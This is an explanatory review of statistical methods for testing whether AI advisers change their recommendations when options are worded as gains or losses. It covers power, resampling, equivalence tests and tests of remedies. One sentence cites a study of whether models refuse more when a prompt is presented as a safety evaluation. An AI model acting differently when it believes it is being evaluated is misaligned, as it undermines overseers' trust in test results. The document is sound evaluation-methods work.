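Miller's alternative is to read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The response variances then disappear from the formula, and 97 scenarios are enough for the interval of plus or minus 5 points. This works only if the model answers without reasoning first. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that users can't turn reasoning off on that model, so a tester has to rely on repeats.

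### When repeats are not independent

Dividing the response variance by K assumes that the random parts of the repeats are independent. According to Lin, this holds when each response comes from a fresh conversation with the same settings, but not when the responses come from one conversation.

Repeats can also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Software may store the answer to a prompt and return it again, in which case 30 repeats give no more information than one. A fixed random seed can have the same effect. At temperature 0, repeats sent together may be processed in batches of the same size and so have the same rounding.

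Even a weak correlation between repeats can make most of them redundant. If each repeat has variance v and each pair has correlation r, the average of K repeats has variance v(1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 30 repeats is about as precise as the average of eight independent ones.

A change to the model during the test is more serious, because it can create a framing gap. Suppose a tester collects all the gain-worded responses on Monday and all the loss-worded ones on Friday, and the company updates the model on Wednesday. The gap then includes any difference between the two versions. To prevent this, the tester should send the gain-worded and loss-worded prompts in a single random order. The tester should also record the exact model version and the time of each call, so that they can analyse the responses from each version separately if the model changes partway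 through.

### How large a gap a test can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose the tester will report a framing effect if the 95% interval excludes zero, and wants an 80% chance of doing so when the true average gap is D. The number of scenarios is

n = 7.85 × (T² + (vG + vL)/K) / D²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding, where 1.96 sets the 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 the 80% power. With the same variances as before, the requirements are:

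| True gap | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,766 scenarios | 511 | 275 |
| 10 points | 442 | 128 | 69 |
| 20 points | 111 | 32 | 18 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of scenarios needed. These numbers are about twice those needed for an interval of plus or minus 5 points, because an interval that wide would exclude zero only about half the time if the true gap were exactly 5 points.

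In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, so Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests. Correcting the paired variance from 1/9 to 1/12 would reduce the 969 to 727. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the correction.

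*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that language models' responses vary much less than people's, so a standard power formula can suggest that very few observations are enough. The paper recommends basing the calculation on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts.

### Recalculating ICE-GUARD's power

Basu and Chakraborty state that 50 decision problems per field give ICE-GUARD 80% power to detect a flip rate of 10% or more. They test whether the flip rate exceeds their 5% noise baseline, and an exact calculation for that test gives much lower power.

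If the true rate is 5%, the chance of at least five flips in 50 problems is 10.4%, and the chance of at least six is 3.8%. To keep false positives below 5%, the test must require at least six flips before reporting an effect. If the true rate is 10%, six or more flips occur only 38% of the time, so the test would miss the effect in most fields with that rate. Accepting five flips would raise the power to 57%, but the test would then report an effect in more than one in ten fields with a 5% rate.

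Reaching 80% power takes about 170 problems per field. With 50 problems per field, the test has about 78% power at a flip rate of 15% and 95% at 20%, so it can detect large effects. Basu and Chakraborty also correct for running 330 tests, which is sensible but lowers the power further.

For ordinary free-form answers, each model was tested on only ten problems per field. A test on ten problems needs at least three flips to detect a framing effect, so if the true flip rate is 10%, it has only a 7% chance of detecting one. Pooling the 11 models gives about 110 comparisons, but if all the models answered the same ten problems, those comparisons form ten clusters. With a correlation of 0.2 between models, they would give about as much information as 37 independent comparisons.

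### Small samples

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which holds that the average of many independent values is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, a 95% interval for a single model's accuracy contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions the rate was lower. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also missed the true value too often. The closest parallel to a framing test was the comparison of two models on the same questions, where the intervals from every method except the Bayesian ones missed the true value too often in small samples.

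The formula fails most visibly when all the answers agree. If a model gives the same recommendation under both wordings in all ten scenarios of a test, the flip rate is 0% and the measured spread is zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 0% to 28%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one for simple proportions. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing.

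Miller, by contrast, recommends the central limit theorem and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. But Miller assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues also accept the theorem for tests with thousands, so they disagree less than it seems. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no exact cut-off, but a framing test with 30 or 50 scenarios is small enough for their advice to matter.

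No method works well with only four scenarios. The tester has to estimate T from four measured gaps, and the usual correction for this, Student's t-distribution, raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.18. A standard error of 14 points then gives an interval of about plus or minus 45 points. Bayesian methods can give a narrower interval, but with so few scenarios its width depends heavily on the tester's prior assumptions. Qiu found that resampling whole clusters is also unreliable when there are few of them. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects.

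### A large test of emotional prompts

Research on emotional prompts shows that a larger sample can change a finding. The original work on EmotionPrompt reported that adding emotional language to a prompt improved accuracy by 8% to 115%, based on 13 to 20 items. Joshi, Sharma and colleagues retested this in *Sticks and Stones* (2026) with 28,000 trials on five recent models and four sets of reasoning problems, using 200 to 1,319 items per condition. They presented each item with positive, negative and neutral wording, and wrote down their four hypotheses in advance.

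Accuracy with positive and negative emotional wording differed by only 0.04 points. The 95% interval, from −0.34 to 0.42, rules out the differences of 2 to 5 points that earlier studies of praise and threats reported. Both kinds of wording scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral wording, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Much of this precision came from pairing. About half of the variation in scores came from differences between items, which cancel out when the same item appears in both wordings. An unpaired comparison of 12,000 positive trials with 12,000 negative ones would have had an interval of about ±0.8 points, even if every trial were independent.

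The study measured accuracy on problems with correct answers, so it is not evidence that advice stays the same whether options are worded as gains or losses. But a framing test that finds no effect should have a similarly informative interval. If four scenarios give a gap of 0 points, with an interval of plus or minus 45, the true framing effect could still be nearly as large as the one in the 1981 disease problem.

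## Estimating the effect and deciding whether it matters

The analysis of a framing test starts with one gap per scenario. In this invented data set, a model has answered six scenarios 20 times under each wording:

| Scenario | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| Customer orders | 75% | 45% | 30 |
| Flood defences | 70% | 50% | 20 |
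| Data recovery | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Lawsuit | 55% | 70% | −15 |
| Pension savings | 40% | 65% | −25 |

### Opposite effects and the average

The signed mean of the six gaps is 10 points. It estimates how far the wording moves the model's recommendations overall, and testers normally report it as the framing gap. But the four positive gaps total 100 points and the two negative ones total −40, so the mean is smaller than most of the individual gaps.

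The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, is 23 points. It doesn't show which wording leads to more choices of the sure option, and chance inflates it. With 20 repeats per prompt, a model unaffected by the wording would still have a mean absolute gap of about 12 points here. Squaring the gaps lets us subtract the part due to chance. The average squared gap is 642, and variation between repeats accounts for about 222 of that. The square root of the remaining 420 is about 20 points, which is a fairer estimate of the typical size of the true gaps.

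The two negative gaps may be due to chance. For the pension savings, the model chose the sure option in 8 of 20 runs under gain wording and 13 of 20 under loss wording, and a 95% interval for that gap runs from −50 to 5 points. A tester should collect fresh repeats for that scenario before reporting that the effect reverses for savings, because the most extreme gaps in a set tend to shrink when measured again.

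Such cancellation is common when two conditions are very similar. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two ways of shrinking a language model to save memory. On 1,000 mathematics problems, the two versions' scores differed by only 0.58 points, yet 9.1% of the answers were right only in the first version and 8.5% only in the second. Singh recommends reporting the rate of individual changes alongside the net difference. A framing test also needs both figures, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net difference.

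### Resampling whole scenarios

A bootstrap shows how much the signed mean depends on which scenarios were in the test. A program draws six times at random from the six scenarios, allowing repeats, and averages the six gaps. It does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages runs from −8 to 28 points.

When the program draws a scenario, it keeps all of that scenario's responses. Resampling the 240 responses individually would treat them as independent and give a narrower interval, about −2 to 22 points. When the tester compares framed pairs with a paraphrase control, each draw should also include that scenario's paraphrases. Yang and colleagues resampled their prompts this way so that they compared the two kinds of change on the same material in every resample.

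With only six scenarios, even the correct bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. An interval based on Student's t-distribution runs from −17 to 37 points. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a similar problem, in which each person contributes multiple texts. With fewer than 20 people and about 30 texts from each, bootstrap intervals from resampling whole people contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Resampling people and then texts within each person worked better, but its intervals were wider than necessary when each person contributed only a few texts.

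The bootstrap works well for larger sets. Zhang and colleagues resampled their 240 scenarios 5,000 times, keeping all the probabilities and models for a scenario together, and got an interval of 30.5% to 34.4% around their flip rate of 32.4%.

### Sign-flip tests and mixed models

A sign-flip test suits a small set in which every scenario has the same design. If wording has no systematic effect, a gap of 30 points is as likely as a gap of −30. The tester can therefore reverse the signs of the six gaps in every possible combination and check how unusual the observed mean is. Of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations, 26 have a mean of at least 10 points in either direction, so the p-value is 26/64, or 0.41.

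The test assumes that the gaps would be spread symmetrically around zero if there were no effect, but not that they follow a normal distribution. Its weakness is that it can't produce a small p-value from only a few scenarios. With six scenarios, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64 = 0.031, which occurs when all the gaps have the same sign. With five, it is 2/32 = 0.063, so the result can't be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

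*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) shows how a small number of runs can make two methods disagree. Du trained a small text classifier three times with a change to its training and three times without. The bootstrap interval for the improvement ran from 0.76 to 1.20 points, well above zero, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.24. Du requires both methods to agree before claiming an improvement. With only three runs, this rule prevents false claims but also makes it impossible to claim a real improvement.

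A mixed logistic regression is more useful when the design has several parts, such as different probabilities and option orders, or when some prompts have more valid answers than others. A simple version is

logit P(sure) = a + u + (c + w)L

As before, L is 1 for loss wording and 0 for gain wording, a is the usual preference under gain wording, and c is the usual effect of loss wording. For each scenario, the new term u is how much that scenario shifts preference towards the sure option, and w is the difference between its framing effect and c. The regression estimates how much u and w vary across scenarios, and the tester can add terms for option order, probability or topic.

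Many analyses include u but leave out w, which assumes that wording has the same effect in every scenario. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of how well language models grade short answers, warns that such simplified models can make conclusions too optimistic because they treat real differences between items as random noise. In a framing test, leaving out w would make 20 repeats of six scenarios look like much stronger evidence than they are.

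Small sets don't contain enough information to estimate both kinds of variation. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tested whether models refuse more requests when the prompt is presented as a safety evaluation. Its main results were based on one difference per request for 20 requests, and a mixed regression was planned only as a check, on a future set of 480. The software can also fail without warning. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a fit that estimated no variation between clusters, although the simulated data contained some, and so reduced to an ordinary regression. For the six scenarios above, the individual gaps and the sign-flip test are enough.

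### Choices near 0% or 100%

Suppose a model chooses the sure option in all 120 gain-worded runs and 114 of 120 loss-worded runs. The gap is 5 points. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of choosing the sure option under gain wording by the odds under loss wording, is infinite because the model never chose the gamble under gain wording. If it had chosen the gamble in just one gain-worded run, the gap would be 4.2 points, but the odds ratio would be only 6.3.

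Chandramouli and Gernand used Firth's correction, a small adjustment to logistic regression that keeps the estimates finite. The estimates can still be very imprecise. In one condition, where GPT-4.1 had a gap of 4 points, loss wording reduced the odds of choosing the sure option by a factor of about 40, with a 95% interval from 2 to about 700.

Gaps have the opposite problem, since they shrink when a model is already close to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 27 points to 7 when the prompt included more information about the options. But in the regression, loss wording divided its odds of choosing the sure option by about 8 both times. The smaller gap means fewer users with these problems would get different advice. The unchanged odds ratio suggests the wording still influences the model as much as before, and a larger gap could return in a problem where the choice is closer.

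The gap should be the main result because it measures how often advice changes, and the odds ratio should serve as a check on it. Varying the sure amount so that some prompts have shares between about 20% and 80% avoids much of the difficulty.

Like the standard-error formula, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width when no scenario has a gap. To avoid this for proportions, Anglin adds an artificial cluster with one success and one failure before resampling. For a flip rate, that means adding a scenario with one pair that flips and one that doesn't.

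### Many models and domains

Testing seven models in four domains produces 28 gaps. If none of the models responded to wording and the 28 significance tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 76%. Testers who highlight the most striking gap will therefore often highlight noise.

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/28, the second with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The first threshold is about 0.0018, and a sign-flip test can't produce a p-value that small with fewer than 11 scenarios. A tester who plans to report each domain separately therefore needs at least 11 scenarios in each.

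Ranking models involves even more comparisons. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations, compared with 4% after a correction. With six real models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards. To compare how strongly two models respond to framing, the tester should subtract one model's gap from the other's in each scenario and test those differences, because a significant gap in one model and a non-significant gap in the other don't show that the models differ.

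### Showing that a gap is small

The six-scenario test found no significant effect (p = 0.41), but its interval includes an effect of 30 points, which would be larger than most studies find in people. Many researchers would still report that wording had no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim only on a non-significant result.

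An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out gaps large enough to matter, since no test can show that a gap is exactly zero. The tester chooses a tolerance, such as 10 points, and then tests two hypotheses, that the true gap is 10 points or more and that it is −10 points or less. If the tester can reject both, the tester can conclude that the gap is within the tolerance. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and 10. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction. Using a 95% interval makes the check stricter.

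How large a gap matters depends on the use. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that there is no universal rule and that people may reasonably choose different limits, so they ask researchers to state and defend their limit. Testers of AI advisers have to work from the consequences because they have no agreed range like the one drug regulators use to decide whether a copy of a medicine delivers the same dose. If an adviser handles 50,000 similar requests a year, a gap of 10 percentage points means that switching all of them from gain to loss wording would change the number of sure-option recommendations by 5,000. A company might accept that for two delivery plans with the same expected result, but a hospital might not accept it for surgery.

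The tester has to fix the tolerance before seeing the results, because a tester who knows that the interval ends at 12 points can find a reason to choose 15. Without a tolerance, the tester can still report the smallest limit that the data support. For the six scenarios, the 90% interval runs from −11 to 31 points, so the data rule out average gaps larger than 31 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a limit an exclusion bound and does not treat it as a finding of equivalence.

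Singh checked 16 published claims that a shrunken language model performed as well as the original, and none came with a numerical tolerance stated in advance. Singh's formula for the number of test items such claims need gives too small a number, because it allows for the estimate falling outside the tolerance on only one side, whereas an equivalence test can fail on either side. If the true difference is zero, the sample sizes given for 80% power provide only about 60%. Lakens's formula accounts for both sides and raises the requirement for the two shrunken models from 2,730 problems to about 3,780.

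By that formula, a framing test with five repeats and the same variances as in the earlier calculations needs 140 scenarios to show that a zero gap is within 10 points, and 557 to show that it is within 5 points.

Large effects in opposite directions can average out to a small mean gap, so to call an adviser stable, a tester needs a second tolerance, for example on how far the flip rate exceeds same-prompt disagreement. When a claim covers several models or domains, each one has to pass. This requires no correction for multiple tests, because the claim is false if even one gap is outside the tolerance, and that gap has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck.

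### The information-card study

Chandramouli and Gernand, of Pennsylvania State University, applied a fixed tolerance to real data in November 2026. They tested whether framing influences a model less when it can read more about its options. Each of their four scenarios had seven information cards, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. Each card had one line about the sure option and one about the gamble. The limit on how many cards a model could open before choosing was 0, 2, 3 or 4.

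The four scenarios, their eight paraphrases and the four mirrored versions made 16 prompts. Six models answered each prompt 30 times at each card limit, which left 11,519 choices after one exclusion. The researchers set a tolerance of 10 points and labeled each gap. A gap is *swayed* if it is at least 10 points and its 95% interval excludes zero, *within threshold* if the whole interval lies between −10 and 10 points, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

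| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62, swayed | 11, swayed | 6, inconclusive | 4, within |
| GPT-4o | 41, swayed | 15, swayed | 9, inconclusive | 6, inconclusive |
| Qwen3 235B | 69, swayed | 2, within | 7, inconclusive | 10, swayed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27, swayed | 17, swayed | 9, inconclusive | 7, inconclusive |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79, swayed | 44, swayed | 28, swayed | 32, swayed |
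| GPT-4o-mini | 60, swayed | 36, swayed | 59, swayed | 66, swayed |

With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them, but only two were within the threshold. GPT-4o-mini's gap with four cards was larger than its gap with none.

The labels distinguish whether a gap is real from whether it is small. GPT-4.1's interval with four cards ran from 0.3 to 9.4 points, so its gap was probably real but within the tolerance. Gemini's interval with three cards ran from 4.1 to 15.7 points. That gap was also real, but it could have been above or below the tolerance, so "inconclusive" refers only to its size. Using 90% intervals instead of the stricter 95% intervals would not have changed the verdicts, because the two closest inconclusive cases would still have extended past the tolerance, to 10.4 points.

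#### Two ways of averaging

The table reports the researchers' "balanced comparison," which uses only the original wording of the four scenarios and their mirrored versions, so each topic counts once under each frame. Their analysis plan had specified a pooled comparison of all 16 prompts, but pooling gives the original scenarios three times the weight of the mirrored ones because only the originals had paraphrases.

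The weights given to the original and mirrored scenarios can change whether a model counts as swayed. GPT-4.1 with two cards had a gap of 0 points on the original scenarios and 22 on the mirrored ones. With equal weights, as in the balanced comparison, its gap is 11 points and it counts as swayed. With weights of three to one in favor of the original scenarios, as in the pooled comparison, its gap is about 5 points, which is within the threshold. Across all the conditions with cards, 2 of 18 gaps were within the threshold in the balanced comparison and 6 of 18 in the pooled one.

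The balanced comparison is the better measure, since a topic should not get more weight just because it has more paraphrases. The plan specified a different comparison, but the switch is unlikely to have been motivated by a wish for good results, since it made the models look worse and the paper reports both comparisons. A tester can avoid this doubt by setting the weights in advance, along with the tolerance.

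#### One scenario behind two results

Most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak prompt worded as 400 certain deaths. In the balanced comparison, across the three card limits, GPT-4.1 chose the gamble 25 times under loss wording, and 24 of those choices were in this prompt. GPT-4o chose it 37 times, 31 of them in this prompt. Without the outbreak topic, the gaps with cards fall to at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and 3 for GPT-4o.

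Dropping the outbreak for this reason would be wrong, since an adviser may well face questions about deaths. But the result limits what the labels mean. The study's intervals treat every run as independent, so they describe only these prompts. With four cards, the published counts imply that GPT-4.1's gaps were 13 points for the outbreak, 3 for the storm, and 0 for the reserve fund and the wildfire. If those four topics are a sample of the problems users might bring, the interval around their 4-point average runs from −6 to 14, and the model is no longer within the threshold.

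The choice of tolerance matters too. Of the 24 gaps in the table, none is wholly within 5 points, two are within 10 and six are within 15. The large gaps of Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini exceed all three limits.

#### Why the cards may not have reduced framing

Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. Its effects came later, its side effects were worse, and its failure would harm more people or property. The models opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs when they could read three or four cards.

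Such reasons can shrink a gap without weakening the influence of the wording. Suppose a model chooses the sure option 95% of the time under gain wording and 50% under loss wording. If the cards add 3 to its logit under both wordings, the shares rise to 99.7% and 95.3%, and the gap falls from 45 points to about 4, even though the wording's effect on the logit hasn't changed. Gemini's steady odds ratio fits this explanation. A fairer test would use cards that favour each option equally.

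The format also changed when cards were added. Without cards, a model read the scenario and answered at once. With cards, it first chose cards and then answered in a second turn, so the extra turn may explain some of the drop between zero and two cards. The format was the same for two, three and four cards. Between two and four cards, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 points in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

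Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios and cards to 198 students. When students opened no more than one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. When they opened two or more, there was no clear difference. These results can't establish that reading more protects people from framing, because each original scenario has only one wording and the two gain-worded ones always came first. Any difference between the frames could come from the topics or the order.

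The students also chose how many cards to read. They opened all four in 54% of the gain-worded decisions and 34% of the later, loss-worded ones, perhaps because they were getting tired. The statistical evidence that the gap depended on the number of cards was also weak, with a p-value of 0.03 in a mixed logistic regression and 0.06 in a related method that averages over participants.

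## Testing whether a remedy removes the effect

A company that finds a large framing gap in its AI adviser can tell the model to ignore the wording, rewrite each request before the model reads it, leave the final decision to fixed rules, or change the model itself. A tester can check any of these remedies by running the same prompt pairs with and without it and comparing the results.

### Setting up the comparison

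The test scenarios should be new to whoever designed the remedy. A developer who keeps rewording an instruction until the order prompts get matching answers may have found an instruction that works only for those prompts. The tester should therefore divide the scenarios before work on the remedy begins, keeping all versions of a scenario together, then give one part to the developer and hold back the rest for the final test.

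The test should cover every held-out pair, not only the pairs that flipped before. Suppose a model picks each option half the time, whatever the wording. About half of its pairs will flip in a first run. If the tester then tries a useless remedy on just those pairs, about half will flip again, and the remedy will seem to have halved the flip rate.

Everything except the remedy should stay the same, including the number of turns in the conversation. In the information-card study, the gap shrank when models could read cards, but the extra turn may explain part of the drop. Both conditions also need repeated runs, because a remedy can change how often a model gives different answers to the same prompt.

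For each scenario, the tester subtracts the gap with the remedy from the gap without it. This difference combines four sets of answers, so it is noisier than a single gap. With 32 scenarios, five repeats and the highest possible response variance, its standard error is about 8 points even if the remedy works equally well in every scenario. The test then has an 80% chance of detecting a 22-point reduction but would usually miss a 10-point reduction. A significant reduction is enough to show that the remedy helps, but to claim that it removes the effect, the tester also needs the remaining gap to pass an equivalence test.

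### Checking that advice still follows the facts

An adviser that always answers "uncertain" has a framing gap and a flip rate of zero. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in language models that judge text, in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They measure invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that should not matter, and sensitivity, the share that change after an edit that should. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity.

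Researchers asked seven models whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, and had human annotators decide which edits changed the correct verdict. When the models' invariance was 0.945, their sensitivity was 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the edits that changed the correct verdict.

A remedy test therefore needs some prompts in which the facts change. In the order scenario, the tester can keep the sure option at 360 orders and set the gamble's chance of saving all 900 at 10% in one prompt and 80% in another. The gamble then saves 90 or 720 orders on average. The tester only has to check that the adviser recommends the gamble more often at 80%, without deciding how much risk is right. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) recommends this kind of check for decisions that have no answer key, but warns that any score depends on the statistical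 model used to calculate it.

The earlier regression, which expressed the effect of wording as a number of orders, can combine both checks. In that example, each extra saved order raised the logit by 0.02 and loss wording lowered it by 1.2. Suppose a remedy divides every coefficient by four. The framing gap at 360 orders falls from 29 points to 7, but loss wording still has the same effect as saving 60 fewer orders (0.3 / 0.005), because the model now also responds less to the number of orders saved. A good remedy brings the wording coefficient close to zero and leaves the coefficient for saved orders about the same.

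### Two remedies tested on FRAMEBENCH-HPS

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies that need no retraining. They drew 40 scenarios from their set, used eight for development and held out 32, eight each from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each held-out scenario at four probabilities, three times in each wording. That made 2,304 responses per condition, or 1,152 gain-loss pairs.

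One remedy added an instruction before the conversational prompt, telling the model to identify the chances of success and failure and to base its advice on them, "not on whether the outcome is phrased in positive or negative terms". The other replaced the framed sentence with one that stated both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome.

| Condition | Flip rate | Yes/no reversals | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
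|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 36.8% | 0.95% | 0.36 |
| Conversational prompts | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

Compared with the conversational prompts, the instruction lowered the flip rate by 11.4 points (95% interval 7.6 to 15.2), and stating both probabilities lowered it by 27.5 points (24.1 to 30.8). Same-prompt disagreement was 7.1% for the conversational prompts.

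Stating both probabilities makes the gain-worded and loss-worded sentences identical. The rest of the prompt was already the same, so the model received the same text twice, and the 6.7% is a second measurement of same-prompt disagreement. This result doesn't show that the remedy removes the framing effect, because even a model extremely sensitive to framing would do well on this test.

Any rewriting that makes the two prompts identical would produce a similar result. If a system rewrote every request to mention only the chance of failure, its advice would be just as consistent, but every user would get the advice that loss wording produces. To find out whether wording still affects the model's advice, the tester has to give the model two different texts, such as one that states the chance of success first and one that states the chance of failure first. If the advice differs, wording still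 matters, and the choice of standard sentence frames the decision for every user.

Stating both probabilities can still be a good remedy in practice, since two users with the same odds should get the same advice. But it depends on correctly converting each user's request into a statement of both probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' prompts had a placeholder for the probability, so the program did not have to extract the number from the text. A real user might write that a surgeon lost two of the last twenty patients, and might sound frightened in the rest of the message. A test of the whole system should start from messages like that and count the failed conversions.

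The instruction faced a harder test, because the model still read two different prompts. It removed about a third of the flips, but it also required the model to state any missing information, which may have led to more "uncertain" answers under both wordings. Comparing the recommendations at a 20% and an 80% chance of success would show whether the advice still changed with the odds. The results also pool three models with different flip rates. With conversational prompts, GPT-4o-mini flipped on 56.5% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 14.1%, so a remedy that worked only on GPT-4o-mini could halve the average.

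Other instructions have worked less well. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that telling models to act as rational investors helped modestly on questions based on prospect theory, while a four-step procedure for rational choice did not help. Giving the models the main findings of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper reduced rational answers by about 29%.

### Leaving the decision to fixed rules

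Basu and Chakraborty tested a remedy they call structured decomposition. The model reads the case and fills in a short form, and a program applies fixed rules to the form. In their lending example, good credit earns two points, and a stable job and low debt earn one each. The program approves the loan if the total is at least two.

| Model | Flip rate, model decides | Flip rate, rules decide |
|---|---|---|
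| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The median reduction was 49%. The rates behind this figure combine changes of framing, name and source, so they don't measure framing alone. Many of the starting rates are close to the study's 5% noise baseline, so part of the reduction may be in ordinary sensitivity to wording.

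Basu and Chakraborty suggest that GPT-5.2 did worse because it filled in the forms inconsistently. Chance may also have contributed. The models decided about 300 problems themselves, while the rules decided up to 1,500, so the two columns don't cover the same pairs. For GPT-5.2, the 95% interval around 3.7% is about 2.1% to 6.4%.

The remedy can fail in some fields. With fixed rules, the framing flip rate fell from 20.4% to 10.0% in finance and from 4.5% to zero in hiring. In education it rose from zero to 16.3%, although the 16.3% figure covers more problems and fewer models.

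Framing can still affect how the model fills in the form, especially if a field calls for judgement. The education form has a field for how well an applicant fits the programme, and the finance form has one for whether a company's fundamentals are strong. A fixed rule can then turn a small change in judgement into a different decision. Suppose a loan applicant has good credit, an unstable job and medium debt. The total is two points, so the program approves the loan. If a negative description leads the model to enter "fair" credit, the total drops to zero and the program refuses the loan.

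The tester should compare the completed forms as well as the decisions, because a changed field may have no effect on the decision in one case but reverse it in the next. For the 900 orders, the form could ask only for numbers and probabilities, which a script can check. The company would still have to choose a rule, such as rejecting any plan with more than a one-in-four chance of losing every order. If the model explains the decision to the user, its explanation can also repeat the request's frame.

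Basu and Chakraborty then revised the instructions for filling in the form, using the flips that remained in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Flips fell from 5 to 4 in 300 problems. Basu and Chakraborty count this drop towards a total reduction of 78%, but a difference of one flip could easily be chance. A fair test would also use problems that hadn't informed the revision.

### Asking the model to reconsider

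*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) presents a prompting method that calls the model four times for each question. The model answers, rewrites the question in the opposite frame, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. The paper tests the method on social stereotypes rather than risky choices. It measures how far a model's bias score differs between positive and negative questions, such as who is good at something and who is bad at it. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reduced this difference by 92% on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups.

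The BBQ questions in this test left out the information needed to answer them, so a model that always answered "Unknown" would get a perfect score. BBQ also has questions with enough information to identify the right person, and a tester could use those to check whether the remedy makes a model evasive.

Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time, which shows how much each contributes. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about disability, the difference between frames was 12.3 points without a remedy, 2.1 when the model only revised its answer, and 0.2 with the full method, so most of the improvement came from revision rather than from seeing the opposite frame. For questions about gender, however, revision alone increased the difference from 3.9 to 5.1 points, and the full method reduced it to 2.5.

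A tester could adapt DeFrame to the order prompts by having the model write the loss-worded version itself. The tester should check each rewrite against the original, as with any other pair, because a wrong number would leave the model comparing two different problems.

### Steering the model's internal state

Hwang and colleagues' reworded dilemmas, which emphasise a value, a time horizon or vivid detail rather than gains or losses, come from FRAGILE, a benchmark with 24,070 base scenarios. Their remedy, VALIGN, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without retraining it. They ask the model which values guide its decisions and record the activations as a direction. They also find four directions in which activations shift when the time horizon or vividness changes. For each new prompt, VALIGN adds the first direction, removes the other four, and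 includes an instruction to rely on the model's core values.

| Model | Flip rate without a remedy | With VALIGN | With an instruction to be objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% | 50.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% | 53.1% |

VALIGN helped all three models, but the Llama result needs another control. Without a remedy, ordinary paraphrases flipped 18% to 23% of Llama's answers, depending on which part of the prompt changed. With VALIGN, even reframing flipped only 13%. VALIGN may have made Llama less responsive to any change in the text, so a tester should also run paraphrases and real changes to the facts with VALIGN on.

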